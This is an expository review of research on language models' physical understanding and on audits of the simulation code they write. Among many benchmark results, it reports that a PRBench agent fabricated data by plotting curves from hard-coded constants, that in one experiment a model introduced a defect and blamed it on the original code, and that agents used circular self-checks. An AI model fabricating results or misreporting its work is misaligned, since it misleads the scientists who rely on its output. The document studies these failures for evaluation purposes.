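Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make the much broader claim that language models cannot generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training data. They compared measurements from an earlier experiment on short circuits, in which a network of diodes limits the voltage, with data from small simulators that GPT-5.2 wrote in response to two prompts. The first prompt named the equipment and gave the ratings of the power supplies, and the second added the full experimental procedure.

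The table shows average values for the 2.5-volt supply. The last row gives the typical difference between the recorded resistance and the voltage divided by the current.

| | Measured | Program from the basic prompt | Program from the full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.913 V | 2.501 V | 0.054 V |
| Current | 8.46 A | 50.0 A | 4.89 A |
| Difference from Ohm's law | 0.0058 Ω | rounding error only | rounding error only |

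Kimuya and colleagues treat the last row as their most striking result. In the generated data, the recorded resistance differs from the ratio of voltage to current by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which they call a physical impossibility. They argue that real voltage and current readings have independent errors, so the recorded resistance should never match the ratio exactly. They conclude that the model handled Ohm's law as algebra and did not represent the process of measurement.

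An exact match cannot be a violation of Ohm's law, since the data satisfy the law perfectly. Nor does it show that the generated data have no measurement noise. According to the paper, the program adds random noise to the voltage and the current separately, then divides the voltage by the current to get the resistance. Suppose the true values are 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and noise changes them to 2.52 and 49.6. The program records a resistance of 2.52/49.6, or about 0.0508 ohms. When the researchers later divide the same two readings, they get the same number, so the difference is zero however noisy the readings are. The prompts had also asked the model to compute the resistance.

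The measured data contain an exact match of the same kind. The recorded power equals voltage times current to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, presumably because the laboratory's software calculated power from the other two. Exact agreement therefore doesn't prove that data are artificial, since these data came from a real experiment. The 0.0058-ohm difference in the measured resistance probably comes from how the software recorded that column. For example, it may have averaged many ratios, which gives a slightly different result from dividing one average by another.

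The paper also reports exact agreement when the model supplied the numbers directly, with differences of around 10⁻¹⁵ ohms. This doesn't strengthen the argument, because dividing one column by another produces the same agreement whoever does it.

Some of the other evidence is stronger. Successive voltage readings had a correlation of 0.47 in the real experiment, because real instruments drift and respond slowly, but only 0.05 in the data from the basic prompt. The program added noise, but each error was almost uncorrelated with the one before.

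More seriously, the program produced readings of 50 amperes, which fail a simple bounds check because the basic prompt specified a sensor rated for 20. According to the paper, the program also gave the supply an internal resistance of 0.5 ohms, which would limit a 2.5-volt supply to 5 amperes, so the readings are unphysical by the model's own assumptions. The model could not have been expected to arrive at 0.913 volts, because the basic prompt never mentioned the diodes, but it had enough information to rule out 50 amperes.

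The program written from the full procedure gave a more plausible current, but its voltage was about 17 times too low. Its voltage also fell as its current rose, which Kimuya and colleagues consider impossible for a resistor. That is true if the resistance is fixed, but if the resistance of the short circuit varies, a drop in resistance draws more current from the supply and leaves less voltage across the short.

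The study's final test, a formula called the Modified Ohm's Law, is also inconclusive. It fits the real measurements slightly worse than a constant voltage would, and the resistance it gives is the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. The study therefore documents some faulty programs from one model, including a clear silent failure, but gives little evidence of a general limit on language models.

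### Looking for a physical model inside a network

A model could predict correctly by representing the forces involved or by recognising a familiar pattern, and its output may look the same either way. To tell which it did, researchers often study the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher gives a model a thousand descriptions of swinging pendulums and records the hidden state, a list of numbers, for each. The researcher then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that matches the pendulum's energy. If the same weights also predict the energy of new pendulums, the hidden states contain information about energy.

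In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models* (2025), Yeongwoo Song and colleagues asked language models to continue a series of values from a physical system. The forecasts improved as the prompt included more of the series. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break the models' hidden states down into simpler components, and found components that correlated with physical quantities such as energy.

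Such a correlation is a reason to doubt that the models only match words, but it doesn't show that they use energy to make the forecast. Energy depends on position and speed, and both can be calculated from a series of positions. A large network calculates so many combinations of its inputs that one of them may correlate with energy by chance. Even a network that does use energy in its forecasts might never check that energy is conserved.

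In their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws. It may not have, because good prediction doesn't require them. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity, and Kepler's laws are enough to predict where a planet will be next week.

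The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then applied what they call an inductive-bias probe, which tests what a network tends to assume when it learns something new from a little data. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a candidate description of the world. For orbits, this is the Newtonian state, made up of the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies.
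2. They create many small datasets in which the value to predict depends only on that state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. They compare the copies' predictions for new cases. If the network organises its knowledge around the Newtonian state, it should treat cases with similar states alike.

The orbit network showed little sign of doing this. In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The recovered formulas did not resemble this law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but not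 forces.

The small network was trained only on orbits, without physics texts or forces, so its results may not apply to general language models, any of which can now state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving general models, including OpenAI's o3, orbits and some of the forces in a prompt and asking for the missing values. The formulas recovered from those answers were wrong too. But finding the rule behind a list of numbers is different from calculating a force on request, and a model that does the first badly may do the second well. The study is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law, but much weaker evidence about what a language model of late 2026 has learned.

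### Irrelevant numbers that change a model's confidence

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked inside language models for a more specific fault, a physics shortcut. They use the term for cases where a model's confidence in the correct answer depends on a detail irrelevant to the physics. One question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the correct answer of 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high for the smallest floor as for the largest.

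The researchers built 155 sets of four questions like this and used software to check that the changing detail could not affect the answer. They counted a model as sensitive to a set if the probability it gave the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 from the first version to any of the others. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of 140 sets and Llama-3.1-8B to 32. Only 25 sets affected both models, so the weakness depends on the combination of model and question.

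The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that were close to the right answer or that restated a quantity in different units. In one question, the correct torque is 6.928 newton-metres, and the text also mentions the torque of an unconnected wrench. Changing the wrench's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000. However, that probability was already only about 10⁻²⁰, and Qwen answered all four versions incorrectly. In cases like this, the measure is of little use for judging the model's confidence in any ordinary sense, because the model had almost no chance of giving the correct answer.

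Mishra and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict which sets would be sensitive from Qwen's hidden states before it wrote anything. The probe scored 0.760, measured as how often it ranked a sensitive set above a stable one, where guessing would give 0.5. A method that needs much less computation, using only the model's uncertainty about its next word, scored 0.727, and the study was too small to tell which was better. Another probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, did just as well at 0.766. The hidden states therefore contain some information about sensitivity, but much of it may reflect how hard a question is. On areas of physics that it had not seen in training, the probe did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

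A probe only shows that information is present. To find out what causes the sensitivity, the researchers used causal patching, which changes part of a network's internal activity and measures the effect on its output. They disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, and tested 20 strongly sensitive sets. The drop in probability disappeared, and on average the irrelevant number now made the correct answer more likely. One head accounted for almost all of the effect. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and Qwen's accuracy on 40 other sets changed only from 70.0% to 71.3%.

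This is much stronger evidence than the probe's score because it identifies a component that helps produce the fault. But disabling the heads overcorrected the problem instead of making the model ignore the irrelevant number. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It also worked poorly in Qwen when the irrelevant change was a unit conversion, such as writing 200 watts as 0.2 kilowatts.

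Real simulation output contains many numbers that are irrelevant to a given check, so this kind of distraction could plausibly affect how a model reads it. But the questions in this study are a few lines long, and the models tested are far smaller than those scientists now use to run simulations.

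## Audits of the simulation code that models write

Scientists who want to know how a system behaves usually ask a language model for a program rather than a prediction. The solver then does the arithmetic, which removes one large source of error, but the program may still describe the wrong system. To measure how often this happens, researchers audit the code, either by comparing it with code that an expert wrote or by comparing the program's results with known correct values. In nearly every audit, models were much better at writing programs that run than programs that give the right answer.

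### GPT-4 sits a computational physics exam

Ali-Dib and Menou ran an early audit of this kind in October 2023. They wrote 47 problems that could appear in a take-home exam for PhD students and asked GPT-4 to solve each one with a particular software package. The packages were REBOUND for planetary orbits, MESA for the interiors of stars, Dedalus for one-dimensional fluid flow, and SciPy for the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system. They read the code line by line, without systematically running it, counted errors in coding and in physics, and gave each solution an overall grade.

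No solution was fully satisfactory, and only about 40% contained enough of the essential physics to barely pass. Between 70% and 90% of the individual lines were fine, but a single bad line can spoil a simulation. For a problem about sound waves, GPT-4 wrote the diffusion equation, which would make a pulse spread out and fade instead of travelling. In another problem, the ends of the domain should have let material flow out freely, but GPT-4 fixed the value there at 1. It also made up a formula for how fast a star loses mass, based on the star's mass squared divided by its radius.

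Across the packages, GPT-4 also confused physical units with the software's internal units and called functions that don't exist. It chose time steps and run lengths without a physical reason, and struggled to define when a simulation had settled and could stop.

A program that calls a missing function stops, but one that solves a diffusion equation instead of a wave equation fails without raising an error. Two people had to read the code to find such failures, which limited how many programs they could check. Their grades also depended partly on judgement, although they agreed on over 90% of the errors in a small sample that both checked.

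### Reading the equations off an input file

Song and colleagues automated this reading for MOOSE, a simulation program whose input files list an equation's terms one by one. Their benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 requests in ordinary technical language, each paired with an input file by an expert. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover flow through porous rock, the bending and permanent deformation of solids, and materials that separate into phases.

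The method works because of how MOOSE represents an equation. It uses the weak form, which comes from multiplying the equation by an arbitrary test function ψ and integrating over the whole object. For the cooling rod, one integration by parts gives

∫ψ (∂u/∂t) dx + ∫α (∂ψ/∂x)(∂u/∂x) dx − [ψ α ∂u/∂x] at the ends = 0

and MOOSE looks for the temperature profile that satisfies this for every choice of ψ. The user never types the formula. An entry called TimeDerivative in the input file adds the first integral, and an entry called CoefDiffusion adds the second, with whatever value of α the file supplies. The last term is the heat flowing through the ends. It vanishes if the rod is insulated, and a separate entry can instead hold the ends at a fixed temperature. Since the full equation is the sum of these entries, anyone who knows what each one adds can work out which problem the file describes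 without running it.

Song and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that checks a model's simulation file using a table of 130 types of entry. It rebuilds the terms, coefficients, boundary conditions and initial conditions from the file, notes whether the problem changes with time, and compares all this with the expert's version. It does this without running a solver or using a language model to judge the result.

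The verifier marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Suppose the request specified a rod with α = 0.5 and both ends at zero. A diffusion entry with a coefficient of 0.5 satisfies the check, and so do two entries with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.3, because they add up to the same term. Violations include a coefficient of 1, a missing condition at one end and a heat source that nobody requested. If the coefficient comes from a table of values that the verifier cannot evaluate, the item is unresolved. A file passes only if every item is satisfied, so a file that the verifier cannot fully interpret does not pass.

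The researchers then tested the verifier by altering the expert files. They made 962 changes that don't affect the physics, such as renaming a variable, reordering the file or splitting a term in two, and the verifier accepted every one. A simpler program that compared the files entry by entry wrongly flagged 742. They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, while 9 were unresolved and 18 left no equation to rebuild. The researchers also ran some of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless changes left the solution as it was, and 75 of the 80 harmful ones changed it.

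This is good evidence that the verifier reads MOOSE files correctly, but its verdicts are only as reliable as the expert files. Song and colleagues corrected 38 terms in 34 of those files during the project. The comparison is also literal, so a correct file that uses different units or a mirror image of the requested shape counts as a violation.

### Files that run but solve a different problem

In the main audit, each model had one attempt at each of the 220 requests. Three models worked from the request alone. In a later round, models wrote a structured summary of the physics they thought the request called for before writing the file.

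| Model | Worked from | Files that ran, out of 220 | Share of those with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request | 145 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | request | 112 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | request | 91 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | request and own summary | 132 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | request and own summary | 78 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | request and own summary | 110 | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | request and own summary | 143 | 68% |
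| GPT-6.1 Terra | request and own summary | 133 | 30% |

"Ran" here also includes files that started to solve before an error appeared. But among the files in the first three rows that ran to completion, the share with a violation was almost the same, between 39% and 56%.

The first three models produced 180 runnable files with violations. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition; some had both. The prompt included instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never to substitute a default such as 1.0.

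To test whether violations changed the answers, the researchers ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the expert's. Many files crashed or could not be compared for other reasons. Of the 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1%, and the median error was 1.93 times the size of the correct solution, nearly twice the error of a file that returned zero everywhere.

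Only 6 of the 48 files that passed every check were off by more than 1%, four of them by no more than 3%. The other two were off by about 100% even though their equations were right. In both problems the solution changes sharply across a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the cells in the models' files were 1 or 2 mm wide. The expert's files used even wider cells, so the expert's solutions missed the layer too. A mesh refinement check would have exposed the problem in both versions, but the verifier doesn't examine the mesh.

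These figures describe first drafts, which the models wrote without being able to run their files or look anything up. All the GPT models also had their reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, at "none". The 68% for GPT-6 Sol is therefore poor evidence of how often a scientist using it normally would end up with the wrong equations. The study gives stronger evidence that checking whether a file runs is a bad way to test it, since every one of these violations would have passed that test.

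### When the specification is wrong

Song and colleagues also tested whether the verifier could help models correct their own files. Each model had one chance to revise the file it had written alongside its summary. In one version, the prompt only told the model to review the file against the request and the summary. In another, the model received the verifier's list of differences between the file and the summary. The researchers compared each file with the expert's version and scored it from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of checks it passed.

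Reviewing their own work barely raised the GPT models' scores. GPT-5.4 went from 0.811 to 0.815 and GPT-6 Sol from 0.798 to 0.816, although more than half of each model's runnable files had contained a violation. This is the closest MooseBench comes to testing whether models recognise their own errors, and the GPT models mostly did not, at least with reasoning switched off.

The verifier's list raised GPT-6 Sol's score further, to 0.840, but reduced GPT-5.4's to 0.778. It also made GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna do worse than they had after reviewing their own files. The verifier worked properly, but it compared the files with summaries that contained mistakes. For example, if a user asks for a rod with its ends in ice, the model might write a correct file but wrongly describe the ends as insulated in its summary. The verifier would then list the entries for the ice as errors, and the model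 would delete them. This kind of mistake explained 28 of the 35 cases in which the list made one of GPT-5.4 mini's files worse. More of GPT-5.4's files ran after this feedback than after self-review, so a user who judged the files by whether they ran would have preferred the worse set.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the mistakes in the summaries a third at a time and repeated the experiment. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores.

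| Share of the summary's correctable mistakes that the researchers fixed | Score after self-review | Score after the verifier's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| One third | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| All | 0.826 | 0.864 |

When the summary was correct, the verifier's list helped the model much more than an instruction to check its own work. With the full expert specification, the list helped more than self-review for all four models the researchers tried.

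No expert file exists for a new simulation, but a user could still read the model's summary, which is much shorter than the input file and requires no knowledge of MOOSE. The experiment suggests that reading it would be worthwhile, because an automatic check will otherwise enforce the model's misunderstanding.

### Benchmarks that mark the results

MooseBench examines the contents of a file. Most other audits grade the program's output, so they can also detect a coarse mesh or a mistake in the final analysis. One of these, *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025), gave models 15 carefully checked problems to solve with COMSOL, a commercial engineering package. Another, *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), has 645 problems in which a model must write a solver for a given equation using one of three open-source libraries.

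The other three papers cover more of the work. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 molecular dynamics problems, each of which requires computing properties such as the density of a liquid or the stiffness of a metal. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to write a solver to animate each of 168 scenes from classic computer graphics papers, including rising smoke, hanging cloth and colliding objects. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the text of 30 physics papers and requires them to reproduce the numerical results from scratch.

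| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FEABench | The requested quantity is within 10% of the correct value | Models rarely got there |
| PDEAgent-Bench | The solver runs, is accurate enough and is fast enough | Success falls after the first stage |
| MDGYM | Every requested quantity is within a set tolerance | 69% of easy problems, 30% of medium and 30% of hard ones |
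| WorldSolver | At least 60 points out of 100 for appearance and physical behaviour | 41% of scenes |
| PRBench | Over 90% for method, code, data and completeness | 0% |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, pass marks and models differ so much. FEABench tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its best set-up, 88% of the commands that the model sent to COMSOL were valid, but one wrong command can ruin the answer. Song and colleagues describe the FEABench agents as rarely reaching the correct value.

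The best agent in WorldSolver, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a working simulation for 82% of the scenes but passed only half of those. Claude Opus 5 was close behind, with 79% working and 37% passing. Half of each score came from physical checks that the agents could not see in advance, such as whether mass was conserved and whether solid objects passed through each other. The other half came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 20 frames from each video. Jiang and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human experts, but a model marking its own videos is still a weakness. The pass mark of 60, which they call preliminary, is also somewhat arbitrary.

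MDGYM is the most informative of the five about why simulations fail. The agents had to choose settings, run the simulation in LAMMPS or GROMACS, two widely used programs, and extract the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each got 90% on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so they evidently knew most of the commands and concepts. Five people who work in molecular dynamics independently simulated 50 of the systems, and all 95 quantities they reported agreed with the reference values. The agents' low scores on the simulation tasks therefore can't be due to vague questions or wrong answer keys, at least in that sample.

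Kumar and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause. Weak models often failed with an error message or gave up early. Stronger models got further, but more often gave a wrong answer from a run with no errors. These silent failures made up 38% of GPT-5.5's failures and 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 1% for Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining failures may therefore be silent.

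Some of the silent failures occur after the simulation has finished. The researchers gave two models the correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the requested quantities. Each model succeeded on 72%. When the models had to solve the same problems from start to finish, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 20% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 44%. Setting up the simulation therefore accounted for many of the failures, but each model still failed on more than a quarter of the problems when given the correct output.

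### Reproducing a physics paper

PRBench has the most discouraging results of these audits. More than 20 research groups at Peking University supplied its tasks, each based on a paper whose results group members had first reproduced themselves. An agent received the paper and a list of the data files to produce. A second agent then compared the first agent's work with the researchers' code and data.

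The best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Averaged over three attempts at each task, it scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, but 43% for the code and only 21% for the data. Data accuracy made up 60% of the overall score, which brought it down to 34%. No agent reproduced any paper to the required standard.

The individual failures resemble those that Ali-Dib and Menou found in GPT-4's code. In one task, on shaping very short laser pulses, the agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of the time window the agent was supposed to report, so nearly every value in the output was zero. In another task, on the structure of atomic nuclei, the agent replaced coupled equations with a single simpler one. The overall binding energies and sizes of the nuclei came out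 reasonably well, so checking only the binding energies would not have revealed that the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million.

### Is the harness to blame?

One objection to PRBench is that its agents did badly because of a poor harness, the software that sets an agent's tools, instructions and limits. The agents had only 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory, and some ran out of memory or time. The set-up also didn't require them to stop and review their results. On this view, the 0% reflects the test conditions more than the models' ability.

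A harness can make a large difference to a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, another test of reproducing published results, when it ran in Claude Code instead of the benchmark team's original harness. The improvement led the team to declare the benchmark solved, although part of the gain came from correcting marking errors. The difference was smaller on PRBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% in the Codex harness and 28.5% in OpenCode.

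Kumar and colleagues, however, found that the harness made little difference when they tested four models in each of three general-purpose harnesses. The choice of model explained 16.4% of the variation in scores on individual problems, and the choice of harness only 0.14%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 58% and 69% of the easy problems in all three harnesses. The agents had a tight time limit of five minutes plus three times the length of the expert's run, but doubling the five minutes on a subset of problems improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by only 4%. All three harnesses were competent, so a bad one might still do harm, and one with built-in physical checks might still help.

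The best evidence comes from *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models under much better conditions. Its benchmark has 56 research projects, set by 42 physicists who had done the work themselves. Each agent had up to ten hours and ran at its highest reasoning effort, and the GPT and Claude models used their own companies' harnesses. The agent had to submit numerical results and a paper, and passed only if the numbers were right and the paper met every essential criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 23.2%. On the numbers alone, they passed 45.8% and 39.3%.

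So better harnesses do not remove the difficulty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, passed just 7.1% in the same harness as GPT-6 Astra, also at its highest setting. This suggests that the age of the models PRBench tested is a better reason than the harness to doubt that its 0% still holds. FrontierPhysics agents have to find their own method, while PRBench agents can read it in the paper. An agent that completes about a quarter of FrontierPhysics projects would therefore probably reproduce at least a few of PRBench's 30 papers, though nobody appears to have published a PRBench score for such an agent.

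### Why audits rarely capture rationalisation

The audits show that silent errors are common in the simulations that models write, and that these errors often involve simple things such as a coefficient, a boundary condition or the order of the data. The audits show much less about how a model interprets the results. When a model in MooseBench worked from the request alone, it never saw the simulation's output, and the prompt required it to return the file without explanation. In MDGYM the agent submits a list of numbers, so a wrong number looks the same whether the agent overlooked a problem or noticed it and explained it away.

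Records of the agents' work provide somewhat better evidence. Qiu and colleagues found that when a PRBench simulation gave a strange result without an error message, agents almost never worked backwards to find the cause. They hardly ever tried a case with a known answer or compared intermediate values with known limits. Usually they accepted the output, failing to notice an error rather than explaining it away.

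In several tasks the agent fabricated data instead. One paper used a method for simulating chains of interacting quantum particles that sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve the solution. The agent's program never did the sweeps, and its plotting scripts drew decay curves from constants typed into the code, without using the simulation. Fabrication is arguably worse than rationalisation, but it is a different failing, because the agent replaced the result rather than defending it. It may also be fairly rare, since Kumar and colleagues found fabricated answers in at most 6% of any model's failed runs.

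FrontierPhysics reports the behaviour closest to rationalisation. Physicists read the full records of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of those marked as failures, far more often than gaps in its knowledge of physics. One typical form was circular self-verification, in which an agent tests its result with a method that depends on the same wrong assumption. Suppose a model leaves the ice out of the cooling rod's input file because it believes the ends are insulated. It might then confirm that the total heat stays constant and take this as proof that the simulation works. But a rod with its ends in ice must lose heat, so the constant total is a sign of the mistake.

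A circular check makes a wrong result look supported, as a rationalisation does, but the 48% also includes other lapses, such as overlooking special cases. The physicists were also explaining failures, so their figures do not show how often the same model caught an error and went on to pass. Solver to System could test this more directly because it used errors planted for the study.

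## Experiments with errors planted in a simulation

To test whether a language model notices errors, a researcher can introduce one known error into a working simulation and ask the model whether the simulation is sound. For example, the cooling rod simulation still runs with a minus sign in front of r, but it is wrong. Because the researcher knows what the error is, they can check whether the model identifies it, as well as whether it judges the simulation unsound. They also show the model correct simulations and count how often it rejects them.

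The design comes from mutation testing, in which software engineers make small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes two difficulties with the method. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so tests should not flag them, and the correct output of scientific software can be hard to determine. Starting from a sound original solves the second problem, because the original supplies the correct output. Song and colleagues altered their MOOSE files in this way, but to test a verifier program rather than a language model's judgement.

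Since the researcher also chooses the errors, a high score may only mean that they were easy to spot.

### Four views of the same system

Eliza Berman and colleagues applied this design to physics solvers in *Solver to System*. They collected 32 short Python programs, eight each for the heat equation, the wave equation, Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow in which shock waves form) and the Navier–Stokes equations (the full equations of fluid flow). Half came from open-source projects, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote the other half. They then made a broken copy of each program by reversing a sign, adding a term that didn't belong or disabling a numerical operation. The broken copies still ran, but their output grew without limit, showed false oscillations or filled with NaN, the marker for an undefined number.

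In the first experiment, researchers gave a model four representations of one system: the code, the governing equation with its initial and boundary conditions, a plain-language description, and a table of the solver's output at ten points in time. Either all four matched or the researchers had altered exactly one. The model had to identify the altered one or report that all four matched. Eight open-weight models, most with about 30 billion parameters, each answered 1,024 such questions three times.

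The models reported a conflict in 63% of the sets with altered code, and in 88% when the table came from the broken twin. But they also reported a conflict in 47% of the sets where all four views agreed, so the 63% is only 16 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. Newer Qwen models were better than older ones at picking out the altered view once they had reported a conflict, but they raised just as many false alarms.

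Some of these false alarms may have been reasonable, because the models had to answer yes or no from a table of output that lacked units, grid spacing and a time step. A model could detect that a hot spot was fading but could not check whether it faded at the right rate.

When the error was in the code, the models wrongly identified the output table as its source in 21% of cases, even though the table came from the working solver and agreed with the equation and the description. A user who believed this answer would look for a fault in the data and leave the broken line in the code. The models also picked the table more often than any other unaltered view when the researchers had altered the description (15%) or the equation (8%).

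To test how much the models relied on the names in the code, the researchers also removed all comments and replaced the names of variables and functions with labels such as "foobar1". This does not change what a program does, but it reduced correct identification of the altered view by 4 percentage points. The largest drops came when the altered view was the table from the broken twin (7.9 points) or the equation (6.4 points), although the renaming did not change either of those views.

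This makes sense because the task is a comparison. Suppose someone has reversed the sign in the heat equation. If the code multiplies "alpha" by "laplacian" and adds the result to the temperature, a model can match the line to the equation almost word for word and see that the signs differ. If the code multiplies "foobar2" by "foobar3", the model must first work out what each name stands for. A model that understands less of the code has less to compare with the equation. With meaningless names, the models more often answered wrongly that all four views agreed, which fits this explanation. When the code itself had been altered, however, the effect of meaningless names was too small to distinguish from zero.

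### Judging a solver before and after running it

The second experiment used two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, each at two levels of reasoning effort. A model first read a program, said whether it would produce a correct physical solution and rated its validity from 0 to 10. It could then take up to six actions, such as editing and rerunning the solver or analysing saved results, before answering again. The test included every solver and its broken counterpart in four versions: with the original comments, with no comments, with misleading comments and with meaningless names. There were 256 programs in total, half of them broken.

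In early trials, a model rewrote a solver, introduced a defect and then reported that defect as a fault in the original. The researchers therefore made the harness show the model the original code again before it gave its final answer.

Running the code raised accuracy most for the model settings that were least accurate from reading alone. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning switched off gained 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 at high effort was already right 93% of the time from reading alone and gained only 1.9 points. At their higher settings, Gemini 3.7 took 2.4 actions on average and Gemini 2.5 took 4.2.

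After running the code, both models rejected at least 120 of the 128 broken programs at either setting. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning rejected 121 of them. It erred mainly on sound programs, accepting only 25% of those with misleading comments. Gemini 3.7 did far better. At high effort it rejected 124 of the broken programs, and its overall accuracy of about 95% implies that it wrongly rejected roughly 7% of the sound ones.

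The misleading comments came from a solver for a different equation, so a heat solver might contain comments about waves. Comments don't affect what a program does, but they are evidence of what its author intended, and the prompt never said which equation the program should solve. A model therefore had some reason to object when code with comments about waves solved the heat equation. Gemini 3.7 was still robust to the comments, and running the code never turned one of its correct verdicts into a wrong one.

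Wrong comments also cause trouble in real projects. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a translated ocean simulation in which a stabilising constant was one billionth instead of 0.1. The simulated central Arctic became unstable after about 110 days of model time. A comment in the code gave the wrong value as fact, which delayed the discovery of the bug by several working sessions.

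The ratings from 0 to 10 help separate poor judgement from strictness. A strict model might reject a sound textbook solver because such solvers are crude, but it should still rate it above the broken version, which has a planted error. Gemini 2.5 with reasoning rated the broken version higher in 15% of pairs before running the code and in 6% afterwards. Without reasoning, the figure went from 12% to 13%, so running the code did not help it tell the two versions apart. Gemini 3.7 almost never rated the broken version higher.

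The models sometimes gave wrong reasons for correct rejections. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each explanation of a correct rejection with the original and broken code. When Gemini 2.5 used its higher reasoning setting, 21% of its explanations made a false claim about the code and 31% missed every real defect. Gemini 3.7 found at least one real defect every time, and only 3.2% of its explanations at high effort contained a false claim. A human expert checked 20 of the explanations and agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro about false claims in 18. In the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked a false claim by Gemini 2.5 and the expert had not, so the 21% may be slightly too high.

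### A reversed sign in Burgers' equation

One of Gemini 2.5's wrong explanations concerned a solver for Burgers' equation, which in its simplest form is

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0

Here u is the speed of the fluid, and u²/2 is the rate at which u flows past a point. A solver adds to each cell whatever flows in through its left side and subtracts whatever flows out through its right:

new u_i = u_i + (Δt/Δx)(flow through left side − flow through right side)

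The broken version swapped the two flows, so each cell gained what should have left it and lost what should have entered. A small example with five cells and Δt/Δx = 0.5 shows the effect.

| | Correct sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| After one step | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0, 0, 1.25, −0.25, 0 |
| After two steps | 0, 0, 0.609, 0.375, 0.016 | 0, 0, 1.641, −0.641, 0 |

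In the left column, the pulse moves to the right and spreads out. In the right column, the middle cell takes from its neighbour and keeps growing. It reaches about 3,200 after eight steps, and on the fifteenth it exceeds the largest number a computer normally stores. As with the unstable rod, the total stays at 1 in both columns, so a conservation check would miss the error, but a bounds check would catch it after one step.

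Gemini 2.5, with reasoning switched off, ran the solver, found NaN values and correctly called the output invalid. It then wrote that the cause was probably a wrong calculation of the shock speed, which the program uses to decide which of two neighbouring cells supplies the flow between them. That calculation was the same in the working version. The model never tested its explanation, and anyone who followed its advice would have edited a correct line and got NaN again. Gemini 3.7 at high effort found the reversed sign by reading the code, then ran the solver and reported the step at which it blew up.

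Even so, Gemini 3.7 made a more serious mistake on a wave equation. The broken twin contained an extra forcing term, which pushes on the wave from outside, violating conservation. The model ran a numerical test, found that the saved values matched what it expected within a tolerance, and declared the solver valid. The test examined behaviour that the faulty solver had produced, much like the circular checks that physicists found in GPT-6 Astra's failed research projects.

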